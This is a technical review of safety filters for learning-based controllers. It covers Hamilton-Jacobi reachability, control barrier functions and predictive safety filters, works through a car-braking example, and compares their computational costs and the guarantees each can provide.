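# Safety filters for learning-based control, their computational cost and the guarantees they keep

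## What a safety filter does, what it costs and what it can guarantee

A safety filter is a program that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. At every control step, the filter checks the controller's proposed command. If that command cannot make the machine violate its limits, now or later, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes a safe command, usually the one closest to the proposed command.

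Engineers use such filters mainly with learning controllers, which are obtained or improved from data. Examples include a reinforcement learning policy, which improves by trial and error against a reward, and a neural network that imitates a slower controller. These controllers can perform very well, but they rarely come with proofs. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), lists the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic". The filter supplies a proof that doesn't depend on how the controller works, so a designer can swap the controller and keep the filter, or change a constraint and keep the controller. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, a paper from Bosch's research division, were motivated by the impracticality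 of redesigning a well-tuned controller every time a constraint changes.

Most of the theory works in discrete time. The state $x$ collects what matters about the machine at one step (positions, speeds, currents), the input $u$ is the command, and a model $x^+ = f(x,u)$ gives the state one step later. The state has to stay in a constraint set $X$ and the input in a set $U$. The controller proposes $u_p$, and a typical filter solves

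$$\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x,u) \in S,$$

where $S$ is a set of states that the designer has certified in advance. Some filters do not look for the nearest safe input. They keep the proposal or replace it with a stored backup command, as in the collision-avoidance filter of Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*. Either way, nearly all the difficulty lies in finding out which states belong in $S$.

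### Why the next step is not enough

If $S = X$, the filter accepts any input that meets the constraints at the next step, even if no input can meet them later. Suppose a car is 2 m from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s. Its brakes slow it by at most 5 m/s², and the filter acts every 0.1 s. The filter lets the car coast because it will still be 1 m from the wall at the next step, but the car needs 10 m to stop.

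Coasting for one step leaves the car 1 m from the wall, so the check passes, but the car is already unable to stop in time. Even if it brakes as hard as possible from the start, it has 1.025 m left after one step and 0.1 m after two, and both states satisfy the constraint. In the third step it covers the last 0.1 m in about a hundredth of a second and hits the wall at 8.9 m/s. By the time the check fails, no input can satisfy it.

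The remedy is to ask how much room the car needs. Full braking from speed $v$ takes $v/5$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so the car covers $v^2/10$ metres before it stops. It can avoid the wall exactly when its distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 5}.$$

At 10 m/s that is 10 m. From 2 m away, only speeds up to about 4.5 m/s are safe.

Some reinforcement learning methods make this mistake. They add a "safety layer" that moves each action to the closest one meeting the state constraints. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) note in *Safety Filtering While Training* that such a layer only tries to prevent violations in the next time step. They find the same problem at the start of a training episode, where a state drawn at random from $X$ may satisfy every constraint even though no sequence of inputs from that state avoids a crash.

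### Invariance, recursive feasibility and permissiveness

TheFORMULA $d \ge v^2/10$ defines a usable safe set because the car can always stay in it. The spare distance is $m = d - v^2/10$. One step of full braking changes the speed to $v - 0.5$ and the distance to $d - 0.1v + 0.025$, which leaves $m$ unchanged. In the last step the car stops early and the brakes hold it, so $m$ is again unchanged. Therefore, if $m$ is not negative now, at least one input, full braking, keeps it from becoming negative.

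The general name for this property is control invariance. A set $S$ is control invariant if

$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is a } u \in U \text{ with } f(x,u) \in S.$$

A safe set is a control invariant set inside $X$. Once the state is in this set, the filter's problem always has a solution, and choosing any solution keeps the state there.

With this set, the filter intervenes late and gently. Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and the controller commands an acceleration of 5 m/s². One step later the car would be 10.975 m away at 10.5 m/s and would need 11.025 m to stop. The filter therefore reduces the acceleration to about 4.8 m/s², the largest value that keeps $m$ at zero or above. As the car approaches the wall, the permitted acceleration falls and eventually turns into braking.

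If two sets are control invariant, so is their union, because a state in either set can stay in that set. Every system therefore has a single largest safe set, which contains all the others. For the car, it is the set just derived, because full braking gives the shortest stopping distance, so a car with $m < 0$ hits the wall whatever it does. For most systems, the largest safe set is harder to write down. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes it by working backwards from the unsafe states. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function whose sign shows whether a state is in a safe set, which is often smaller than the largest one.

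A predictive safety filter describes the set only implicitly, by planning at each step a backup trajectory that ends somewhere known to be safe. Such a filter needs recursive feasibility, which means that if its planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Park and colleagues prove this for their filter with the usual argument. In their single-robot experiment, each acceptable plan ends with the robot at a standstill, and the filter stores the last plan that passed. If no new plan passes, the filter applies the next input of the stored plan and appends one more input that holds the robot still. The result is again a complete and safe plan, so by induction a plan exists at every later step if one existed at the start. The plan has to be long enough to contain the whole stop, which for the car at 10 m/s means 2 seconds, or 20 steps. The one-step check on the car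 lacks recursive feasibility, since it has solutions at the first two steps and none at the third.

A good filter must be permissive as well as safe, because a filter that never lets the car move is perfectly safe. Permissiveness measures how much of the largest safe set, and how many of the safe inputs, a filter allows. For example, a designer who assumes brakes of only 3 m/s² gets the set $d \ge v^2/6$, which is also control invariant but makes a car at 10 m/s keep a distance of 16.7 m instead of 10 m.

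*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes if and only if the proposed action would take the state out of the largest safe set. This is the upper end of the scale, and real filters fall short of it by varying amounts, which can be measured in several ways. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares filters by their "filter-inactive sets", the states in which the filter leaves the controller's command unchanged. These sets depend on the controller as well as the filter. Park and colleagues use a probability instead. If their filter overrides a command, a continuation drawn at random from the distribution that the filter samples has at most some small probability $\epsilon$ of being safe.

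### Four costs

Safety filters have at least four costs, and a design that lowers one commonly raises another. Papers on fast filters often report a single speed-up, so it helps to check which cost it refers to.

Offline design is the work done before the machine runs. HJ reachability stores values on a grid over the state space, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wabersich and colleagues put the practical limit at fewer than six variables. Using simpler shapes to represent the safe set can greatly reduce computation time. For a simulated chain of five inverted pendulums with ten state variables, they computed a safe set in about one second using zonotopes, a family of symmetric shapes. A classical method that looks for the largest safe set had not finished after 24 hours. The zonotope method computes an inner approximation, which leaves out some safe states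 and so makes the filter more restrictive.

The average online time is how long one evaluation of the filter usually takes during normal operation. On the pendulum chain it was 3.4 ms, against a sampling period of 100 ms. A predictive filter needs little offline work because its known safe endpoint can be small and simple, but it has to solve a planning problem online at every step. Calling the filter less often reduces the average computing load. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) describes a spacecraft experiment in which a trigger rule cut the number of optimization problems from 2,401 to 142, without making any single problem easier to solve.

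A proof of safety requires the filter's worst-case computation time to stay within the sampling period. An average well below the period does not guarantee safety if one evaluation in a million runs over. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, warn that a numerical solver may fail to return an answer within the update period, and that using one in an aircraft's flight control loop means certifying it for all possible flight scenarios. The Bosch group faced this problem on a real electric motor with a sampling period of 150 µs. They solved the filter's optimization problem offline for all states, which gave 127 regions, each with a simple formula. On the motor's control hardware, the mean evaluation time was between 14.5 and 23.7 µs, depending on tuning, and the upper bound over all regions was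 28.04 µs.

A bound on worst-case execution time has to refer to actual hardware. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) gives a method whose number of arithmetic steps grows only as $n \log n$ with the number of inputs $n$, but notes that a step count alone does not establish a worst-case execution time. That requires analysing the compiled program, including its floating-point operations.

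A filter also slows training if the controller learns with it in place. Reinforcement learning can take many millions of steps, and the filter has to run at each one. At 3.4 ms per call, the filter alone would take almost four days over 100 million steps run one after another. Researchers usually shorten training by running thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor, but Mestres and colleagues call solving an optimization problem at every action computationally prohibitive in that setting. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, over 10,000 steps of a simple pendulum task, moving unsafe actions to the boundary of the safe set made training at least four times slower, and another correction method took almost twice as long again. A more efficient implementation could narrow the gap.

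### Six kinds of guarantee

"Safe" covers very different claims in this literature. The list below runs roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

Invariance with a perfect model. If the machine follows $f$ exactly, then

$$x(0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(k) \in S \subseteq X \text{ and } u(k) \in U \text{ for all } k \ge 0.$$

The filter guarantees that no violation occurs, provided its model is accurate. If the model assumes the brakes deliver 5 m/s² but they deliver only 4.5 m/s², a car that starts braking from 10 m/s at exactly 10 m from a wall hits it at about 3 m/s.

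Invariance under bounded disturbances. Here the model carries an error term, $x^+ = f(x,u) + w$, and the designer knows a set $W$ that contains every possible $w$. The safe set has to satisfy

$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is a } u \in U \text{ with } f(x,u) + w \in S \text{ for all } w \in W.$$

Again no violation occurs, and the assumption is much easier to believe, so this guarantee is more useful on a real machine than the previous one. However, the filter is less permissive. If the brakes may deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s², the car has to plan for 4, and at 10 m/s it needs 12.5 m to stop. The guarantee also depends on $W$ being right. Engineers who estimate $W$ from data can make it too small, and then the proof doesn't apply to the real machine.

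Input-to-state stability (ISS) of the safe set. Write $\|x\|_S$ for the distance from $x$ to $S$, which is zero inside. The safe set is ISS if

$$\|x(k)\|_S \le \beta(\|x(0)\|_S, k) + \sigma\!\left(\sup_j \|w(j)\|\right),$$

where $\beta$ shrinks to zero as $k$ grows and $\sigma$ grows with the size of the errors, starting from zero. In words, the state approaches a neighbourhood of the safe set and remains there, and small errors make for a small neighbourhood. That neighbourhood may reach past the constraints. For a current limit or the edge of a lane a brief and slight excess is often tolerable; for a wall it is not, unless the designer enforces stricter limits than the real ones and so leaves room for the overshoot.

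Unlike invariance alone, ISS gives a state that is already outside the safe set a way back. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, argue that this matters in practice because sensor noise and unmodelled dynamics often push the system into states where a filter with hard constraints has no solution. They prove ISS for a filter that uses a learned approximation of a barrier function. The proof needs a bound on the approximation error and a larger region around the safe set that the state cannot leave, which holds if the errors and disturbances are small enough. In the Bosch group's paper, the exact filter keeps the safe set invariant, but the version with a neural network has only the weaker guarantee of ISS.

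Safety with a stated probability. The usual form is

$$\Pr\left[x(k) \in X \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,T\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Some results bound the chance of a violation at each single step, which is a far weaker guarantee than a bound over the whole horizon $T$. At 0.1 s per step, an hour has 36,000 steps. If each step is safe with 99.99% probability and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through the hour without a violation is under 3%. The probability in a guarantee may also describe an event other than a safety violation. For example, the $\epsilon$ of Park and colleagues bounds needless interventions, while the safety of their filter rests on the induction argument and does not depend on $\epsilon$.

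A bound on the long-run error rate. Here violations may happen, but only so often:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}[x(k) \notin X] \le \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the car may spend 36 seconds of an average hour in violation, and the formula allows those seconds to come all at once. The constrained Markov decision process, a similar formulation in reinforcement learning, caps the expected total of a safety cost, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_k c(x_k,u_k)] \le d$, where $d$ here is a budget. Schoellig and colleagues describe this formulation as trading strict invariance for probabilistic or average guarantees. Oh and colleagues object that it still permits rare but catastrophic failures on individual runs. Limiting an average is sensible for constraints on wear or discomfort, but it is a poor way to handle collisions.

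Many learned filters have been tested but have no theorem that guarantees safety, and tests alone can support only limited claims. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that if a system fails in none of $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. After 50 trials without a failure, the exact bound is still 5.8%. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 runs, a team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, all under the conditions that the machine will meet in use.

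### A valid state estimate and an answer on time

Every guarantee above depends on the filter receiving the true state, or an estimate with a valid error bound, and returning its answer before the machine needs it. Formal statements often omit both conditions.

If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and its sensor reports 10 m to the wall when the true distance is 9.5 m, the filter treats the state as safe even though the car can no longer stop in time. The theorem about $d \ge v^2/10$ is still correct, but it doesn't protect the car because the true distance doesn't meet its condition. A known bound on the measurement error lets the filter add a large enough margin. If the error is at most 0.5 m in distance and 0.2 m/s in speed, a car that measures its speed as 10 m/s needs a measured distance of about 10.9 m or more. Without such a bound, no margin can guarantee that the car will stop in time.

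A late answer from the filter has a similar effect. If the answer comes one step late and the previous command, full acceleration at 5 m/s², stays in force, the car covers another 1.025 m and reaches 10.5 m/s. It then needs 12.05 m to stop, where 10 m would have been enough. A designer who knows the longest possible delay can account for it in the safe set. The event-triggered spacecraft filter does this, and its proof assumes exact state information and a known bound on computation time.

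Sampling can make a safety filter fail even when its computation is instantaneous. Many barrier-function results assume continuous time, where the filter can react as soon as the state reaches the boundary. A digital filter measures the state only every 0.1 s. At 10.05 m and 10 m/s, the car is inside its safe set, so a filter that checks only the present state lets it coast. One step later, the car is at 9.05 m but needs 10 m to stop, so it collides at about 3 m/s even under full braking. Gao and colleagues caution that continuous-time guarantees do not automatically carry over to sampled or delayed execution. They also call for a fallback in case the optimization fails. The car could use full braking, which requires no computation and works from every state in the safe set if the filter applies it immediately.

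## Safe sets computed in advance, up to 2018

The two oldest approaches to safety filtering do the hard work before the machine runs. HJ reachability computes the largest safe set numerically from the model. A control barrier function is usually a formula that an engineer writes and must then prove valid. Both approaches leave little to compute at each control step, but they need very different amounts of preparation, and their proofs fail in different ways.

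### Working backwards from the unsafe states

HJ reachability starts from a function $\ell(x)$ that is negative exactly where the state violates a constraint. For the car driving towards a wall, $\ell$ can simply be the distance $d$. The method then computes a safety value $V(x)$, which is the lowest $\ell$ the machine will ever reach from $x$ if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. In discrete time this takes a short recursion, which Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, use to build a filter for machines that estimate their state with a neural network. In the notation used so far, it reads

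$$V_T(x) = \ell(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \min\Big(\ell(x),\; \max_{u \in U}\, \min_{w \in W} V_{k+1}(f(x,u)+w)\Big).$$

The inner minimum gives the worst disturbance for each input, and the maximum gives the best input. The outer minimum with $\ell(x)$ accounts for a current violation. Without it, the recursion would test only whether the state is safe at the end of the horizon, so a car that had driven through an obstacle and out the other side would count as safe. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call the unsafe states found without this term a backward reachable set and those found with it a backward reachable tube, which is what a safety filter needs.

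For the car, with 0.1 s steps and no disturbance, the best input is always full braking. One step back from the end, a car at 10 m/s has a negative value if it is closer than 0.975 m. This threshold rises to 1.9 m two steps back, 7.5 m ten steps back and 10 m twenty steps back. It then stays at 10 m, because the car stops within twenty steps. Repeating this for every speed gives $V = d - v^2/10$, the spare distance derived earlier by hand, and the states with $V \ge 0$ form the largest safe set.

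Stopping the recursion early is dangerous because after ten steps it still classifies a car at 8 m and 10 m/s as safe. He, Shi and colleagues (2023) note in *State-action control barrier functions* that when the recursion starts from the constraint function, theory guarantees a usable certificate only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

Most of the literature works in continuous time, where the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, write it as

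$$0 = \min\Big\{\ell(x) - V(x,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{w} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w)\Big\}.$$

The usual filter built on $V$ is a switch:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_p & \text{if } \min_{w} V(f(x,u_p)+w) \ge 0,\\ \arg\max_{u'} \min_{w} V(f(x,u')+w) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The filter leaves the controller alone until the last safe moment, then applies the safest input available. Engineers call this "least restrictive", but it can make the ride rough. For example, suppose the car is at 12 m and 10 m/s, and the controller always requests full acceleration. The first request would give a negative value, so the filter brakes fully. At the next step the car is at 11.025 m and 9.5 m/s, where acceleration is safe again, so the filter allows it. One step later the filter brakes fully again. The command has swung between −5 and +5 m/s² twice in three steps. A filter that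 picks the nearest safe input would have reduced the first acceleration request to 4.8 m/s² instead of braking.

Choi and colleagues warn of this jerkiness. They also warn that in continuous time the fallback input depends on the gradient of $V$, often only on its sign, so a small numerical error can flip the command from one extreme to the other. Using the safest input all the time would avoid the switching, but wherever $V = \ell$ the machine could never move closer to a constraint.

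### What the grid costs and how its errors matter

The standard tools update $V$ at every grid point in every step of the recursion. The figures below assume 100 points per dimension and 4 bytes per value.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kB |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 MB |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 MB |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 TB |

The car needs two variables. A rigid body moving freely in space needs twelve, which would take 10²⁴ points.

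Faster hardware has helped mainly with small problems. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, report that earlier robotics work typically spent minutes to hours on each computation. Their own solver, on one workstation graphics card, handles a three-state pursuit problem with 51 points per dimension in 9 ms. A four-state problem takes 16 ms with 31 points per dimension and 0.22 s with 51. That is fast enough to recompute some small safe sets while the robot is moving. At the same speed per point, the six-state grid in the table would take about nine hours, and storing its values once would require 200 times the card's memory. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the exponential scaling is unchanged.

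Splitting the problem saves more computation. If a six-state system separates into two three-state parts, two grids of 10⁶ points replace one of 10¹². Bansal and colleagues describe similar exact decompositions, whose parts may share states and inputs, for quadrotor models with six and ten states. Where no exact split exists, a designer can treat some states as disturbances, which keeps the guarantee but shrinks the safe set. Neural networks can also represent $V$ without a grid, but their values are harder to certify.

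A second practical limit is that each value function applies to only one environment, because the function $\ell$ encodes the obstacles, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out. A robot would need a new $V$ each time someone moved the furniture in its building.

With the exact $V$, the switching filter keeps the state inside the largest safe set for every disturbance in $W$, and it intervenes only when the proposed input could take the state out. No other filter in this field has a stronger guarantee. But the numerical tools compute an approximation $\hat V$ that converges to $V$ as the grid gets finer, and convergence alone does not bound the error on a given grid. Suppose the grid has a point every 1 m/s and the filter uses the value at the nearest grid point. At 10.4 m/s it uses the value for 10 m/s and understates the stopping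 distance by 0.8 m. A car that starts braking 10 m from the wall then hits it at almost 3 m/s. Interpolation makes the error much smaller in this example but does not eliminate it in general.

The computed set also depends on choices inside the solver. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with an established one on the four-state problem and found that its unsafe set was 7.1 to 7.5% smaller. The two programs differed in how they extended the values past the edge of the grid and in how much numerical smoothing they added. When both choices were matched, the sets agreed to within 0.6%. This agreement is some evidence against programming errors, but it doesn't show how far both sets are from the true one. Value functions have kinks, where high-order schemes lose their accuracy.

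A safety margin is the natural response, and it has to be larger than it first appears. Suppose the designer knows that $|\hat V - V| \le \epsilon$ everywhere. Then $\hat V(x) \ge \epsilon$ proves that $x$ is safe now. But the fallback input maximizes $\hat V$ instead of $V$, and the best that one can prove about the next state is

$$V(x^+) \ge V(x) - 2\epsilon.$$

In the worst case, an error of 1 cm could use up 2 m of margin over 100 steps. Keeping the full guarantee requires an extra argument, such as a proof that the fallback input keeps the state in a set the designer has checked exactly.

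### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions avoid the grid by asking for less. Instead of computing the largest safe set, the designer proposes a function $h$, takes the states with $h(x) \ge 0$ as the safe set, and proves one inequality about it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out the version that most later work uses. Their models are control-affine, which means that the input enters linearly:

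$$\dot x = f_0(x) + g(x)u.$$

Robot arms, aircraft and cars often fit this form. A continuously differentiable $h$ is a CBF if, at every state in the safe set, some input $u \in U$ satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)^\top \big(f_0(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The left side is the rate of change $\dot h$. With the common choice $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the condition gives $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so $h$ may shrink but never becomes negative. Earlier barrier methods required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere. For the car with $h = d - v^2/10$, that would mean full braking at any distance from the wall. The term $-\alpha(h)$ lets the car approach the boundary, at a speed that falls as it gets closer.

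Once the sensors have measured $x$, everything in the condition except $u$ is a known number. Writing $b = g(x)^\top \nabla h(x)$ and $r = \nabla h(x)^\top f_0(x) + \alpha(h(x))$, the condition becomes

$$b^\top u + r \ge 0,$$

which is linear in $u$ however nonlinear $f_0$, $g$ and $h$ may be. The filter looks for the input closest to the proposal that satisfies it:

$$\min_u \tfrac12\|u - u_p\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^\top u + r \ge 0.$$

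This is a quadratic program, and with a single constraint it needs no solver. If the proposal satisfies the constraint, it is the answer. If not, the answer lies on the boundary of the permitted half-space, and the shortest way there runs along $b$, so $u = u_p + \lambda b$ for some $\lambda > 0$. Substituting this into $b^\top u + r = 0$ gives $\lambda = -(b^\top u_p + r)/\|b\|^2$. One formula covers both cases:

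$$u = u_p + \frac{\max\big(0,\,-(b^\top u_p + r)\big)}{\|b\|^2}\, b.$$

When $b = 0$, the input has no immediate effect on $h$ and needs no correction. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the same solution in the form of the nominal input plus a multiplier times $b$.

For the car, $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = a$, so $\dot h = -v - va/5$. At 20 m and 10 m/s, $h$ is 10 m. With a gain of $\gamma = 0.5$ per second the condition is

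$$-10 - 2a \ge -5, \quad\text{so}\quad a \le -2.5 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

If the controller proposes coasting, $b = -2$ and $r = -5$, which gives $\lambda = 1.25$ and the same −2.5 m/s². The switching filter would have allowed full acceleration here. The barrier filter starts braking while the car still has twice the distance it needs, and it changes the command smoothly. The gain sets how early braking starts. At the same state, a gain of 1 allows coasting and a gain of 2 allows the full 5 m/s². A low gain therefore makes the filter less permissive even with the largest safe set.

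The approach became popular because it requires little online computation. Ames and colleagues note that controllers based on similar quadratic programs had already run at 200 Hz to 1 kHz on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars. They applied their own method to adaptive cruise control, where the program must keep a safe distance even if the car can't maintain the desired speed.

### When the quadratic program is not safe

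The car's barrier function is valid because full braking leaves the spare distance unchanged and so satisfies the condition at every state in the safe set. A barrier function chosen less carefully can fail in several ways.

The obvious candidate, $h = d$, fails because its derivative, $-v$, doesn't contain the acceleration. In any given state, the condition therefore accepts every input or rejects every input, so the filter has no influence. Ames and colleagues give constructions for cases where the input acts only through a higher derivative, but caution that these may not work when the input has limits. In 2016 they called designing barriers for that case an open question.

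Their cruise control example shows how input limits can invalidate a barrier. A common driving rule is to keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds, which suggests $h = d - 1.8v$. This is a valid barrier if the car can brake with unlimited force. For the car and the wall, with braking limited to 5 m/s², it fails at both moderate and high speed. At 10 m/s and 18 m from the wall, the car is on the boundary of the supposed safe set, where the condition requires braking at 5.6 m/s². The quadratic program therefore has no solution, although the car could stop in 10 m. At 20 m/s, a gap of 36 m satisfies the rule, but the car needs 40 m to stop.

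If the program leaves out the limits, it can require more braking than the brakes can deliver. Ames and colleagues build the limits into the barrier. For lane keeping, they subtract the distance the car drifts sideways while it brings its lateral speed to zero, which gives a term $\dot y^2/(2a_{\max})$ of the same form as the car's $v^2/10$. This requires a formula for the best evasive manoeuvre. No such formula is known for most machines, so engineers often use a smaller set that they can prove safe. Wabersich and colleagues instead start from a convex invariant set and turn it into a barrier.

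Even valid barriers can conflict. If the barrier for the wall requires $a \le -2.5$ and another for a truck close behind requires $a \ge -2$, no input satisfies both. Mestres and colleagues observe that merging several barriers into one may shrink the safe set and still doesn't guarantee a solution. For linear systems with linear safety limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives the region where a solution exists, so a designer can check it in advance. No comparably general test is available for nonlinear systems.

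A filter with a valid barrier can also fail if it acts only at intervals, because the theorem of Ames and colleagues covers only a controller that varies continuously with the state and acts at every instant. Suppose the car is standing still 2 cm from the wall. Its speed is zero, so $\dot h$ is zero for every acceleration and the condition permits all of them. A filter acting continuously would intervene as soon as the car moved. A filter with a 0.1 s step lets the car accelerate at 5 m/s², and at any gain the car hits the wall after 0.09 s, before the filter acts again.

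The gain matters when the car is moving fast. With $\gamma = 20$ per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s with 10.4 m left only has to brake at 1 m/s². One step later it is travelling at 9.9 m/s and needs 9.801 m to stop, but has only 9.405 m left, so it can no longer stop in time. With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, the filter would have required braking at 4.9 m/s², and the car would have remained safe. A designer can prevent such failures by adding a margin that covers the largest possible change in the condition during one step, though the filter then permits fewer actions.

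The alternative is to put the next sampled state into the condition directly. Schoellig and colleagues give the discrete-time version as

$$h(f(x,u)) - h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)), \qquad \alpha(r) \le r,$$

which implies $h(x^+) \ge 0$ whenever $h(x) \ge 0$. It correctly rejects full acceleration for the stationary car. But the input now sits inside $f$, which sits inside $h$, and the constraint is generally no longer linear. The filter's problem is convex if $h(f(x,u))$ is concave in $u$. The car meets this condition because its dynamics are linear and $h$ is concave.

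Going around an obstacle is enough to break it. Let a robot with position $p$ move by $p^+ = p + \tau u$, where $\tau$ is the time step, and let it stay outside a disc of radius $R$ with $h = \|p\|^2 - R^2$. In continuous time the permitted inputs form a half-plane, $2p^\top u \ge -\alpha(h)$. In discrete time they are the inputs that land the robot outside a circle,

$$\|p + \tau u\|^2 \ge R^2 + h(p) - \alpha(h(p)).$$

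The robot may be allowed to pass the disc on either side, but the average of the two inputs drives it into the disc. A solver that improves its answer step by step can settle on the worse side, or fail to find a safe input that exists. Nonlinear dynamics cause the same difficulty even when the barrier has a convenient shape, as He and colleagues explain. Using a neural network as the barrier adds to the difficulty. The program that needs little computation therefore has a proof for continuous time, while a proof that fits a digital controller often requires a program that takes more computation to solve.

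### Barrier functions built from reachability values

HJ reachability constructs a certificate automatically but suggests a crude filter, and barrier functions give a smooth filter but no general recipe for the certificate. This makes it attractive to use the value function as the barrier. Choi and colleagues show when that works. After an infinite horizon $V$ no longer depends on time, and the differential equation implies that wherever $V$ has a gradient in the safe set,

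$$\max_{u \in U} \nabla V(x)^\top f(x,u) \ge 0 \ge -\alpha(V(x)).$$

This is the barrier condition, and it holds under the input limits. If $V$ is differentiable throughout the safe set, it is therefore a valid CBF for the largest safe set. This is true for the car, whose value function and barrier have the same formula. In general, $V$ has kinks, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good, and the classical definition of a CBF doesn't allow kinks.

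Choi and colleagues therefore defined a control barrier-value function, which puts the barrier's decay rate into the reachability problem itself:

$$B_\gamma(x,T) = \min_{\text{disturbance}}\; \max_{u}\; \min_{0 \le s \le T} e^{\gamma s}\,\ell(x(s)).$$

Here the disturbance can depend on the input so far but not on future inputs. The factor $e^{\gamma s}$ gives less weight to close approaches further in the future. With $\gamma = 0$ the function is the ordinary safety value. For any $\gamma \ge 0$ the states with $B_\gamma \ge 0$ are exactly those from which the machine can remain safe over the horizon $T$, so the smoother behaviour doesn't shrink the safe set. The differential equation has one extra term, $\gamma B_\gamma$, and for control-affine systems the online filter is again a quadratic program. In the paper's simulations of a double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) and a simple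 steered car, the resulting control was less jerky than the switching filter's.

The kinks remained a theoretical problem until Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, extended the definition of a CBF to cover them. At a kink, where $h$ has no gradient, they require the inequality to hold for every smooth function that touches $h$ from above there. They prove that the functions meeting this weaker condition are exactly the time-invariant control barrier-value functions. These are also exactly the continuous functions that guarantee that some control signal keeps the state in the set and limits how fast it approaches the boundary. The maximum of two such functions also meets the condition, so a designer can merge two safe sets without losing the certificate.

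Hirsch and colleagues guarantee only that a safe control signal exists, which is weaker than guaranteeing a well-behaved filter. In one of their examples, the state follows $\dot x = u$, the input can only be +1 or −1, and the barrier is $h = 1 - x^2$. Switching between the two inputs keeps the state in the set, but the only continuous control laws are the two constant ones, and both drive the state out. The theory also does not reduce the computation needed to find the certificate. Choi and colleagues still solve for $B_\gamma$ on a grid, with the same exponential growth as for $V$, and acknowledge that the method does not scale well by itself.

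## Planning a backup trajectory at every step, 2018 to 2022

A predictive safety filter searches for a backup plan at every control step instead of using a precomputed safe set. The designer supplies only a small set of known safe states where each plan must end, and the filter computes the plans online, one state at a time.

The method adapts model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first input and plans again at the next step. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) used this idea to certify the commands of learning controllers on linear systems with additive disturbances. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) extended it to nonlinear models learned from data. Many other filters start from this predictive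 safety filter (PSF) and remove part of its computation.

### The planning problem and its proof

With an exact model, the filter solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \;& \|u_0 - u_p\| \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & x_0 = x(k), \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \\
& x_i \in X, \quad u_i \in U \quad \text{for } i = 0,\dots,N-1, \\
& x_N \in S_f.
\end{aligned}$$

The horizon $N$ is the number of planned steps, and $S_f$ is the terminal set. For the car driving towards a wall, $S_f$ can be the states in which the car has stopped in front of the wall. Only the first input appears in the objective. The others are used to prove that the first is safe, and the filter normally discards them at the next step.

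The proof needs a terminal controller $\kappa_f$ that keeps the machine in the terminal set $S_f$, a subset of $X$. For every $x \in S_f$, the input $\kappa_f(x)$ must lie in $U$ and the next state $f(x,\kappa_f(x))$ must lie in $S_f$. For the stationary car, $\kappa_f$ holds the brakes. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) suggests two general choices for $S_f$: a neighbourhood of a stable steady state, or a possibly conservative set with a known safe controller.

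Suppose the problem has a solution at step $k$, with inputs $u_0^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*$ and states $x_0^*,\dots,x_N^*$. The filter applies $u_0^*$, and because the model is exact, the machine arrives at $x_1^*$. Now drop the input just used and append one from the terminal controller:

$$u_1^*,\; u_2^*,\; \dots,\; u_{N-1}^*,\; \kappa_f(x_N^*).$$

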